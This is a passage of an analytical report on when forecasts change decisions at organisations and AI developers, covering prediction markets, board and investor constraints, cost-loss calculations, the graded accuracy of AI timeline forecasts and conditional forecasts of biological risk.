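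Managers sometimes objected to a prediction market because it worked. Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned of four companies where senior managers had a market shut down or restricted after it forecast problems with a project. One of these projects, which they couldn't name, became a well-known fiasco. They suggest several reasons. An executive whose project is failing may not want anyone to be able to measure this until later. Management may already know about the problem and not want everyone else to hear of it, or may think that optimistic employees work harder. A reliable forecast of failure could also be inside information, which would oblige a listed company to stop its staff trading shares or tell investors early.

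The founder of Inkling Markets, which supplied the software for Ford and Koch, gave a similar account in 2026. He wrote that his companies had worked with more than 150 organisations, and that those that cancelled did so because too few employees took part or because leaders didn't use the results, never because the forecasts weren't accurate enough. He thought leaders ignored the results because using them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control. He has an obvious reason to blame his customers rather than his product, but Cowgill and Zitzewitz's four cases support his account.

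*The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) studies how to design markets that keep traders' information private, because an employee with bad news about the company may otherwise keep it to herself, which would make the market too optimistic. Privacy might protect her from an angry manager, but the manager could still close the market.

### A practitioner's account

The executive director of the Swift Centre, the forecasting consultancy that took part in the funding dispute, thinks forecasters share the blame when forecasts go unused. He was previously a senior adviser at the British Treasury, where he led the team handling its economic and financial response to the war in Ukraine. He made three main criticisms in 2026.

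The first was that forecasters answer the wrong questions. They spend weeks on the exact wording of a question, but the senior officials he met often didn't know which risks to look at. People who had built AI forecasting tools likewise told him that their users wanted help finding the important questions more than they wanted a probability.

He also described how probabilities get removed from advice before it reaches a minister. A submission first goes through senior officials and the minister's private office, who are likely to send it back as too technical if it contains a raw percentage. If the percentage does get through, the minister may not know what to do with it. He said he had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

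Finally, he argued that forecasters care too much about accuracy, because decision-makers won't notice whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. In his view, the benefit comes when two people in the same meeting discover that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart, a gap that words like "likely" would have hidden.

A rough example shows why this could help an AI developer. Suppose two executives are asked for the chance that criminals will use the company's next model in a serious cyberattack:

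chance of attack = chance the model is capable × chance of attack if it is

| | Model is capable | Attack if it is | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Second executive | 90% | 30% | 27% |

The forecasters agree about what the model can do but disagree about how criminals would behave. Another capability test would therefore waste money, but a week with people who study cybercrime might bring their forecasts closer together. If they had reported only their average of about 50%, nobody would have known why they disagreed.

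These claims rest on one practitioner's experience, mostly with British ministers and officials. He also sells workshops, so he gains if people value the forecasting process more than the forecast. Executives at AI developers can read graphs, and some publish their own probabilities, so his point about questions probably applies to them more than his point about gatekeepers does.

### What a forecast needs before anyone acts on it

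These studies suggest seven things that affect whether an organisation uses a forecast.

| Factor | A forecast goes unused when | Example from other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody has the job of responding to it | Google's executive did respond, because the missed goal was the company's own |
| Timing | It arrives after the decision | Managers who gather evidence for a choice already made |
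| Access | It doesn't reach the person who decides | Officials who remove percentages from a minister's papers |
| Authority | The person who believes it can't change the plan | Leaders who study a change their colleagues won't accept |
| Incentives | It embarrasses someone powerful | Markets shut down after forecasting trouble |
| Secrecy | The people who know most can't discuss it | Google kept its advertising revenue out of its markets |
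| Cost of reversing | Changing course costs too much | Ford could drop a vacuum cleaner before putting it in any car |

Nobody has tested this list by comparing many organisations, so its explanations are only plausible, and a forecast could go unused for a reason that isn't on the list. The public record on AI developers does allow a rough check.

### Who can act at an AI developer

Safety frameworks have made specific people responsible for acting on some forecasts. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer had to decide whether a model might have crossed a threshold. When Google DeepMind's model passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, staff already knew they were supposed to respond, and they did. OpenAI has not given anyone similar responsibility for its 2018 promise to stop competing with a rival close to AGI.

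The person responsible for acting on a forecast also needs resources. The leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team had a forecast and a public pledge of computing power, but other people controlled the GPUs.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds a majority of its votes, so he can act on a forecast as soon as he believes it. He did roughly this with Meta's data centres in 2025. But nobody can make him act on a forecast he dislikes. The model in *Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* also implies that a leader who needs no one's agreement has little reason to ask for forecasts before making a change.

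Boards are supposed to check executives, but they can have less power than they appear to. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Although the dispute wasn't about a forecast, directors who wanted to stop a training run because of one would face many of the same employees, who own shares and could join a competitor.

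Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to remove Altman, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This is her account, and she had fallen out with the company. If she is right, the directors couldn't have applied any forecast to the launch, because they didn't know it was happening.

Anthropic's trustees own no stake in the company, so they should be freer to act on unwelcome forecasts. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Even if shareholders never use this power, the trustees may avoid decisions that could lead shareholders to use it.

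### What staff can say

Employees at AI developers often know about problems first, as they did at Google. Whether they speak up depends partly on what they stand to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy that May after the press reported it, and he kept the shares. In June, he and 12 other current and former employees of AI developers published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Few forecasters would give up that much money to publish a forecast, so the public had probably been hearing from an unusually determined minority.

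Staff may now have more influence inside the companies. OpenAI's researchers helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they had test results. It is easier to stop a release with evidence of what a model recently did than with a forecast of what its successor might do.

Secrecy makes it harder for AI developers to run internal prediction markets. A developer can't let all its employees bet on when its next model will be able to hack a bank, because anyone who saw the market price could infer how the model was progressing. Restricting the market to a few trusted people would avoid leaks, but those people would mostly be the ones building the model, and at Google the people working on a project were the most optimistic about it. A better group might be security staff and researchers from other teams, who know the technology but whose own deadlines don't depend on the model.

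Anthropic's sale of shares in November 2026 also gives it the legal problem that Google faced. An accurate internal forecast that the next model will be late could now move the share price, so the company's lawyers have a reason to limit who sees it.

### What it costs to change course

Investors and competitors affect how expensive it is to act. A simple rule for changing a plan is:

change course if *p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

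Here *p* is the forecast chance of harm, *L* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of it that changing course would prevent, and *C* is the cost of changing course. Suppose a developer's staff forecast a 20% chance that a new model will cause $5 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $1 billion. The table uses invented costs to show what the company should do if it counts damage to everyone, not just to itself.

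| When the forecast arrives | Cost of changing course | If the company can prevent all the harm | If a rival would cause 70% of it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | $100 million | Change ($1 billion prevented) | Change ($300 million prevented) |
| Just before release | $500 million | Change ($1 billion prevented) | Carry on ($300 million prevented) |

The forecast is equally good in all four cases, but it loses its effect when it comes late and a competitor is close behind. In February 2026, Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its pledge to pause. A company that ignores damage to other people will carry on more often than the table suggests.

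Investors increase *C*. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so a long delay to a new one would quickly reduce its income while its computing bills continued. Anthropic chose a six-week delay despite these costs, but it made that decision before the main training run had started, when changing the plan was cheapest.

Executives also have personal reasons, such as avoiding embarrassment, not to reverse a decision they have defended in public. The founder of Inkling Markets described this as one of the main reasons organisations leave forecasts unused. This motive is hard to document at AI developers because executives don't admit to it publicly.

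### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. The classic example of such a forecast in technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the cheapest kind of chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that it would keep doubling every year for ten years, from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years.

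The industry then started planning around the trend. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need and when. A company that made chip-printing machines could invest years ahead because it expected its customers to be ready. Chipmakers expected to lose sales to competitors if they fell behind. Moore came to regard his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Physical limits slowed progress when components became extremely small, but the forecast probably helped the industry go as fast as those limits allowed.

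A small model shows how far this can go. Suppose the actual chance of AGI within five years depends partly on how likely investors and developers think it is, because belief brings in money:

actual chance = 20% + 0.5 × believed chance

If everyone believes the chance of AGI is 40%, it is 40%, so the forecast is correct. If a famous executive persuades everyone that it's 60%, the actual chance rises to 50%. His forecast is still too high, but by 10 percentage points instead of the 20 it would have been if he had kept quiet.

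A warning can turn out to be wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a developer would have a 30% chance of a serious security breach if it did nothing, and each percentage point of forecast risk leads it to spend enough to cut the risk by half a point. A forecast of 30% would lower the risk to 15%. The forecaster would then look alarmist, even though the forecast had halved the risk.

This is difficult to show in any particular case. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses the prediction markets on whether President Biden would end his re-election campaign. On Polymarket, the probability rose from about 19% before his June 2024 debate to around 50% the next day, and the paper argues that donors and party figures used the number to judge whether he could still win. Biden did withdraw, but his bad debate influenced both the market and the donors, and the paper concedes that the evidence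 can't show whether the market hastened his decision.

AI timelines raise the same difficulty. Developers buy more computing power partly because they expect powerful AI soon, and the extra computing power makes it arrive sooner. Yet most of Anthropic's orders for computing power in 2026 followed demand from customers, who would have wanted a better coding tool whatever anyone predicted about AGI. Forecasts of fast progress probably speed up the race somewhat, and a forecaster who worries about the race has to weigh that against the value of warning people.

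### Forecasts that pay

AI developers also gain from dramatic forecasts. Investors will pay more for a company that might automate most work than for one that sells a good chatbot. In 2015, Elon Musk urged OpenAI's other founders to announce $1 billion of funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. A dramatic forecast can attract support in the same way as that pledge.

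Dramatic forecasts may also attract staff. Cowgill and Zitzewitz note that people may choose an employer partly because they are optimistic about its future. A developer that predicts AGI in two years will therefore tend to hire people who already believe the prediction, and their agreement will make it look better supported than it is.

Developers also control much of the evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that reports of how much AI speeds up AI research come largely from researchers at the developers, who have an incentive to emphasise the speedup, while the data that could check their reports is private. Researchers can also be honestly mistaken. They cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers thought the AI tools of early 2025 had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the experiment is little guide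 to how much they help today, but it is a reason for some caution about the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported.

How much should an outsider learn from an executive who says that AGI is near? That depends on how likely he would be to say it if he didn't believe it:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance he says it if he believes it / chance he says it if he doesn't)

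Suppose an executive says AGI is near, and an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that he believes it. If the executive would say so 90% of the time when he believed it, and 60% of the time when he didn't, because the claim helps to raise money, the outsider should now be 60% sure that he believes it. An action that would harm the executive greatly if he were wrong is stronger evidence. If he would take it half the time when he believed AGI was near but only 10% of the time otherwise, seeing that action alone should move the outsider from 50% to 83%.

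The best reply to the charge that developers' forecasts are just marketing is that their leaders suffer the consequences if they are wrong. Dario Amodei, for example, could bankrupt Anthropic by ordering too much computing power. Sarma and colleagues likewise count capital investment among the more informative signals, because investors are well informed and have their own money at stake.

The reply works better for spending than for public statements. Leaders risk little by making a forecast in an interview, and they don't always suffer when they miss a date by years. In 2016, Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. It didn't, but Tesla still became one of the most valuable companies in the world, and Musk later had no trouble raising billions for his AI company, xAI. Even when leaders spend money, they share the losses with others,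 such as the suppliers that have guaranteed some of Anthropic's payments.

A leader who risks his company on a forecast shows that he believes it, but he may still be wrong. When Google employees bet on their own projects' deadlines, they risked only raffle tickets. They knew more about the work than almost anyone, but on average their bets did worse than those of colleagues on other teams.

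## How accurate must a forecast be before it should change a decision?

A forecast needs to be accurate enough to fall on the correct side of the probability at which the decision-maker should switch from one action to another. It can be some way off and still lead to the right decision, and even an excellent forecast may not change what the decision-maker does.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a developer can pay *C* for a safeguard that completely prevents a loss of *L*, and that without it the loss will happen with probability *p*. If the developer buys the safeguard, it pays *C* whatever happens. If it waits, it loses *pL* on average. It should therefore buy the safeguard when:

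*p* × *L* > *C*, so *p* > *C*/*L*

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule and use it to decide, for example, whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. The newsvendor rule for ordering compute and the rule for deciding whether to change a plan follow the same logic.

If the safeguard costs $10 million and the loss would be $100 million, the threshold is a 10% probability of the loss. Revising the forecast from 8% to 12% therefore reverses the decision, while a larger revision from 30% to 50% doesn't change it, because the developer should already have bought the safeguard at 30%.

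A wrong decision costs little, however, when the true chance is close to the threshold. If the true chance is 12% and the developer waits because its staff said 8%, the mistake costs $2 million on average. If the true chance is 50%, the same forecast costs $40 million on average. Executives should therefore worry less about whether a forecast is exact than about whether the true chance could be far on the other side of the threshold.

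### What a forecast is worth

The same reasoning can show how much a forecast is worth. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 15% chance of arriving before a developer's next test. Early safeguards cost $20 million and would fully prevent a $100 million loss if it did. The threshold for adopting them is therefore 20%, so without a forecast the best choice is to wait, at an expected cost of $15 million.

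With a perfect forecast, the developer would buy the safeguards only when it needed them, so it would pay 20 in 15% of cases, or 3 on average. That is 12 less than its average cost without a forecast, so no forecast can be worth more than 12 here.

Now suppose a forecasting team warns the developer in 80% of the cases where the capability is coming (its hit rate) and in 20% of the cases where it isn't (its false-alarm rate). The developer buys the safeguards whenever the team warns it.

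| What happens | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability arrives after a warning | 12% | 20 | 2.4 |
| The capability arrives without a warning | 3% | 100 | 3.0 |
| The team gives a false alarm | 17% | 20 | 3.4 |
| Nothing happens and the team is silent | 68% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 8.8 |

More than half of the team's warnings are false, but its forecasts are still worth 6.2 (15 − 8.8) because a warning raises the chance from 15% to 41% (12/29), which is above the threshold.

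A team can do better than chance and still be worth nothing. With a 60% hit rate and a 50% false-alarm rate, a warning would raise the chance only to 17%, so the developer should wait anyway. For a warning to change the mind of a developer that would otherwise wait, the team needs:

hit rate / false-alarm rate > [*C* / (*L* − *C*)] × [(1 − *p*) / *p*]

With the numbers above, the hit rate must be at least 1.42 times the false-alarm rate. The forecasts' value also depends on how likely the danger was to begin with. This table is for the team with the 80% hit rate.

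| Chance before the forecast | Best choice without it | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Wait | 0 |
| 15% | Wait | 6.2 |
| 20% | Either | 9.6 |
| 50% | Buy the safeguards | 0 |

In the last row, the developer should buy the safeguards even without a forecast. It would gain nothing by skipping them when the team was silent, because the chance would still be 20%. A developer should therefore pay most for forecasts about decisions where its options otherwise look almost equally good.

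### Where the rule fails

The cost-loss rule treats a loss of 100 as five times as bad as a loss of 20. That is reasonable if the company can recover from either, but it can't make up for a ruinous loss with later successes. A 2% risk of ruin might look acceptable for one model, but a developer that accepts it for 20 models in a row has about a one-in-three chance of ruin:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Setting *L* to a huge number doesn't solve this, because the threshold then falls almost to zero and any speculative danger justifies any expense. Sarma and colleagues raise this objection to the common argument that people should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. They add that the harm from too much caution is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. A developer could instead limit the total risk of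 ruin it will accept over several years and find the cheapest way to stay below that limit.

The rule also requires a probability that people accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that its panel's median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems were low, yet a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. Such disagreement doesn't affect the decision if all the estimates fall on the same side of the threshold. If they range from 12% to 60% and the threshold is 10%, the developer can buy the safeguard without first resolving the disagreement.

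If the estimates fall on both sides, the developer can compare its possible regrets. In the example above, unnecessary safeguards waste 20, while going without necessary ones costs 80 more than buying them would have. A developer that wants to minimize its greatest possible regret will buy the safeguards. This method ignores how likely each outcome is, so it makes sense only when nobody trusts the probabilities.

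Finally, the developer's action may change the odds. Delaying a training run, for instance, makes a dangerous capability less likely to arrive before the next test. The developer then needs two forecasts, *p*₀ if it does nothing and *p*₁ if it acts, and it should act when:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

If a delay cuts the chance from 15% to 5%, it is worth up to 10.

### What people predicted for 2025

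These calculations are only as accurate as the forecasts they use. The most detailed public test of short-term AI forecasts is a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people answered the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

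The respondents came mostly through social media and a newsletter, and they expected unusually fast progress. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The AI researchers whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed put the same milestone at 2047.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
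| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = an expert's solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
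| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but the FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards, but the combined forecast was almost exactly right.

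The Cybench miss was partly due to an error in the survey, which gave the best score so far as 35%. Binksmith and colleagues later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

The forecast was furthest off on revenue. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date; the true value at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast also implied 3.4-fold growth, while actual growth was about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting point, 3.4-fold growth would have given only about $22 billion.

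Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified contained it, so people were slightly too cautious. Only 58% of the revenue ranges did. This overconfidence is worrying for anyone ordering compute, because how much to order depends on the chance of unusually high or low revenue as well as on the median.

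The survey also asked respondents how likely OpenAI's risk ratings for its models, which ran from Low to Critical, were to rise in several areas. The median estimate was 60% for a rise to Medium in cybersecurity and 65% for a rise to Medium in autonomy, and both happened. The median was only 30% for a rise to High in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts that rise as having happened too, though Binksmith and colleagues had said in May that they wouldn't be able to settle the question because OpenAI had changed its rating system.

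Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated this danger. But a developer with a 20% threshold, as in the example above, would still have prepared after seeing a forecast of 30%, so the forecast was accurate enough for that decision.

### Forecasts over longer periods

Forecasters have been less accurate about AI when they looked further ahead. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. In a paper released in September 2025, the institute reported that both groups underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

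The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The forecasters' skill is hard to judge from this 48% hit rate without knowing how likely they thought each prediction was, because anyone can raise their hit rate by predicting things that are more likely to happen.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. A forum post, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction rated clearly wrong was that open-source models would fade.

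### How *AI 2027* has held up

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of real events with the pace it predicted. For instance, the scenario had companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

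| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors considered most of their qualitative predictions on pace, including that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that coding agents would start to work more like employees.

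The overall grade depends heavily on how the authors combined the results. They averaged across categories, such as compute and revenue. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The grade for time horizons was 104% against a typical run of the group's model that matched the story's pace, but 66% against the graph the group had published, which contained an error. The authors disclosed all this, but they were grading their own predictions.

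In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't show that progress sped up. They thought the story's account of AI automating coding in early 2026 was very accurate. The account of mid-2026 was less accurate, because the Chinese government hadn't merged the country's AI projects as the story described.

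In the scenario, the leading company also reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation in 2026. Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, well above the prediction, but its November share offering valued it at only about $1 trillion.

### Early results for 2026

In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. Five covered tasks that were given about an 80% chance, and five covered harder tasks that were given about a 20% chance. If those probabilities are right, about five of the ten predictions should come true by December.

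*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that by 13 August AI had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. These were among the easier tasks. Of the harder ones, AI had arguably managed research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though people doubted that it could write the paper, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

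The author thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted, but ten predictions are too few to be sure. Two AI models helped score the predictions and sometimes disagreed. The author also chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may have been too cautious again. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5 hours. The expert forecast implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. If it doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo estimates, it would pass six hours by the end of the year. METR has since changed its set of tasks, which may make it harder to tell which forecast was right. AI Digest's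 survey of predictions for 2026, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, will offer a broader test once the year is over.

### Why good benchmark forecasts don't validate a timeline

Predicting last year's benchmark scores well is not much reason to trust someone's date for AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers.

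A year is also too short to reveal errors that compound. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another expects them to double every five. Their one-year forecasts are 8-fold and 5.3-fold growth, which would be hard to distinguish given METR's wide confidence intervals. Their five-year forecasts differ by a factor of eight.

A well-known 2020 model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when developers would have enough compute for transformative AI, had a similar problem. According to a retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much developers would spend and how much compute their money would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and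 the real rate a 243-fold one. She had based the 30% figure mainly on one paper about an older image-recognition task, on which progress had been slower than at the frontier.

Nobody can check forecasts of AGI directly, because it hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues warn that people who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. They also cite an analysis of 95 past AI timelines, which found that experts and non-experts made similar predictions.

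Benchmark scores are just as weak a guide to economic effects. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's problems are much tidier than real AI research, a weakness they share with METR's time-horizon tasks. In 2025, people predicted benchmark scores fairly well but were far off on revenue and public concern. One participant, who writes Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

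### Do plans need a precise timeline?

If timelines are this uncertain, developers could make plans that don't depend on them. Sarma and colleagues recommend investing in work that would be useful in many possible futures, such as safety research and better ways to test models. In their view, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They think it matters more that informed estimates of its arrival have moved much closer over the past five years. They still think forecasting can help planners decide what to watch and when to reconsider.

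This is good advice for a government building up expertise, and its main audience is the US government. It is less convincing for a developer. Anthropic's compute commitments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, or about $350 billion over three years. A company that expects powerful AI in 2027 also can't prepare for it with safeguards that won't be ready until 2029.

How much a change in a forecast matters to a developer depends on how long its safeguards take to build. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. If a safeguard must be ready by the median date and takes eight months to build, the latest start moved from early 2029 to late 2027. Both dates were far off, so the developer had nothing to change in April 2026. If the safeguard takes two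 years, the latest start moved from late 2027 to mid-2026, only a few months away. Because a median leaves an even chance that the automated coder arrives sooner, a cautious developer would already have begun.

Developers can also narrow some of the uncertainty themselves. In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed a simple model based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers write code with AI. It assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially:

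months needed = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they put the automated coder 21 months away, in spring 2028. But METR's study had measured an uplift of at most 1.2, probably an underestimate, while staff at Anthropic reported about 4. The date moves to spring 2029 with an uplift of 1.2 and to autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4. A developer deciding when to start work on a safeguard that takes two years to develop could wait only if the lowest estimate was right, so carefully measuring its own engineers' uplift could be worth far more than it costs.

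Timelines matter most when a developer can't afford everything. Suppose it has money for one of two safety projects. Quick fixes to current models are worth 40 whenever powerful AI arrives. A research programme is worth 100, but only if powerful AI arrives after the programme finishes in January 2030. The developer should choose the programme if:

chance of arrival after January 2030 × 100 > 40

A developer should choose the research programme if the chance that powerful AI arrives after January 2030 is above 40%, and the quick fixes if it is below. In the August update, Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the project's model. He thought the model was overconfident and lowered this to 60%. If an automated coder counts as powerful AI, the model's figure leaves a 30% chance of a later arrival, which favours the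 quick fixes, while Halstead's own figure leaves 40%, which favours neither option. His forecast also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so a developer that expects a slowdown has reason to choose the research programme.

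## Which methods tie forecasting to decisions?

Few public forecasting questions about AI are closely tied to anyone's decision. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere complains that one of the first questions in a Metaculus tournament was how many papers on language processing researchers would post online by 2030. He thinks a forecast is more valuable when someone commissions it for a specific decision, such as whether to leave a job to start a company.

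### Conditional forecasts

To use conditional forecasts, a company names the outcome it cares about, lists events and actions that could change it, and asks forecasters how likely the outcome would be given each one. It can then see which events and actions make a large difference to that probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological risk is the best public example of tying forecasting to decisions. It reports the median expert's estimates of the risk of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028.

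| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protection against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk. Protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and a law on DNA orders together remove 0.85 percentage points. But a developer controls only the jailbreak protection, so for its own decision it needs an estimate of how much risk that protection would remove without the law.

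A developer also needs to know how much harm the outcome would do. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates this harm for epidemics caused by lone attackers. In its model, AI that enabled more science graduates to make a virus capable of causing an epidemic and plan an attack would raise the annual risk of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or $100 billion of harm. A developer could use a figure like this in the cost-loss rule, though the model relies heavily on expert judgement.

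Most experts in the biological study expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could already match top virologists on the laboratory test. An expert who had given both median answers should then have raised the estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters for the Active Site trial, the median was still 0.3%, even though their question counted a wider range of outbreaks. The two groups weren't the same, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update as their earlier answers implied, but it suggests that a company should ask its forecasters again once a condition has come true instead of assuming they still hold their earlier view.

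Parry and colleagues questioned the same people before and after a trial showed that language models had helped novices less than expected. Of the 65 who returned, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

Their survey also shows how to turn a test result into a threshold. The median estimate of the risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices with language models succeeded in a repeat of the trial, and 1.3% if 50% did. A developer unwilling to accept a risk above 1% could draw a straight line between those points and act when about 38% succeeded.

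### Which test would change people's minds?

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to find out which evidence about automated AI research people would find convincing. In a pilot, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. This would require effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Tripling the pace means cubing the yearly growth factor, so the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example would become 729-fold.

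| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption narrowed the gap between the superforecasters and the experts from 12 points to 2.5. A very high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given them little new information because many already expected AI to achieve it by 2027. This comparison can help a developer choose which evaluations to pay for. But the gap narrowed almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts, so the month-long test is unlikely to change a company's plans if its leaders already think like the experts.

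The two groups also disagreed about what a threefold acceleration would do to society, even when they assumed it happened. For each of the pilot's four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. METR cautions that the sample was small and that participants' answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science.

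### Why a condition isn't a cause

The biggest weakness of conditional forecasts is that they may not show what an action causes. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight imagines two prediction markets on Tesla's share price. Bets in one count only if the board fires Elon Musk, and bets in the other only if he stays. Even if a new chief executive would be slightly better, the price could be lower in the first market, because traders might think that a board chair who fired Musk must hate him and would go on to damage Tesla in other ways.

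The same thing could happen with a delayed release. Suppose 20% of a developer's models have a serious flaw, and the developer delays 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. Delay halves the chance of a serious incident, from 30% to 15% for a flawed model and from 2% to 1% for a sound one.

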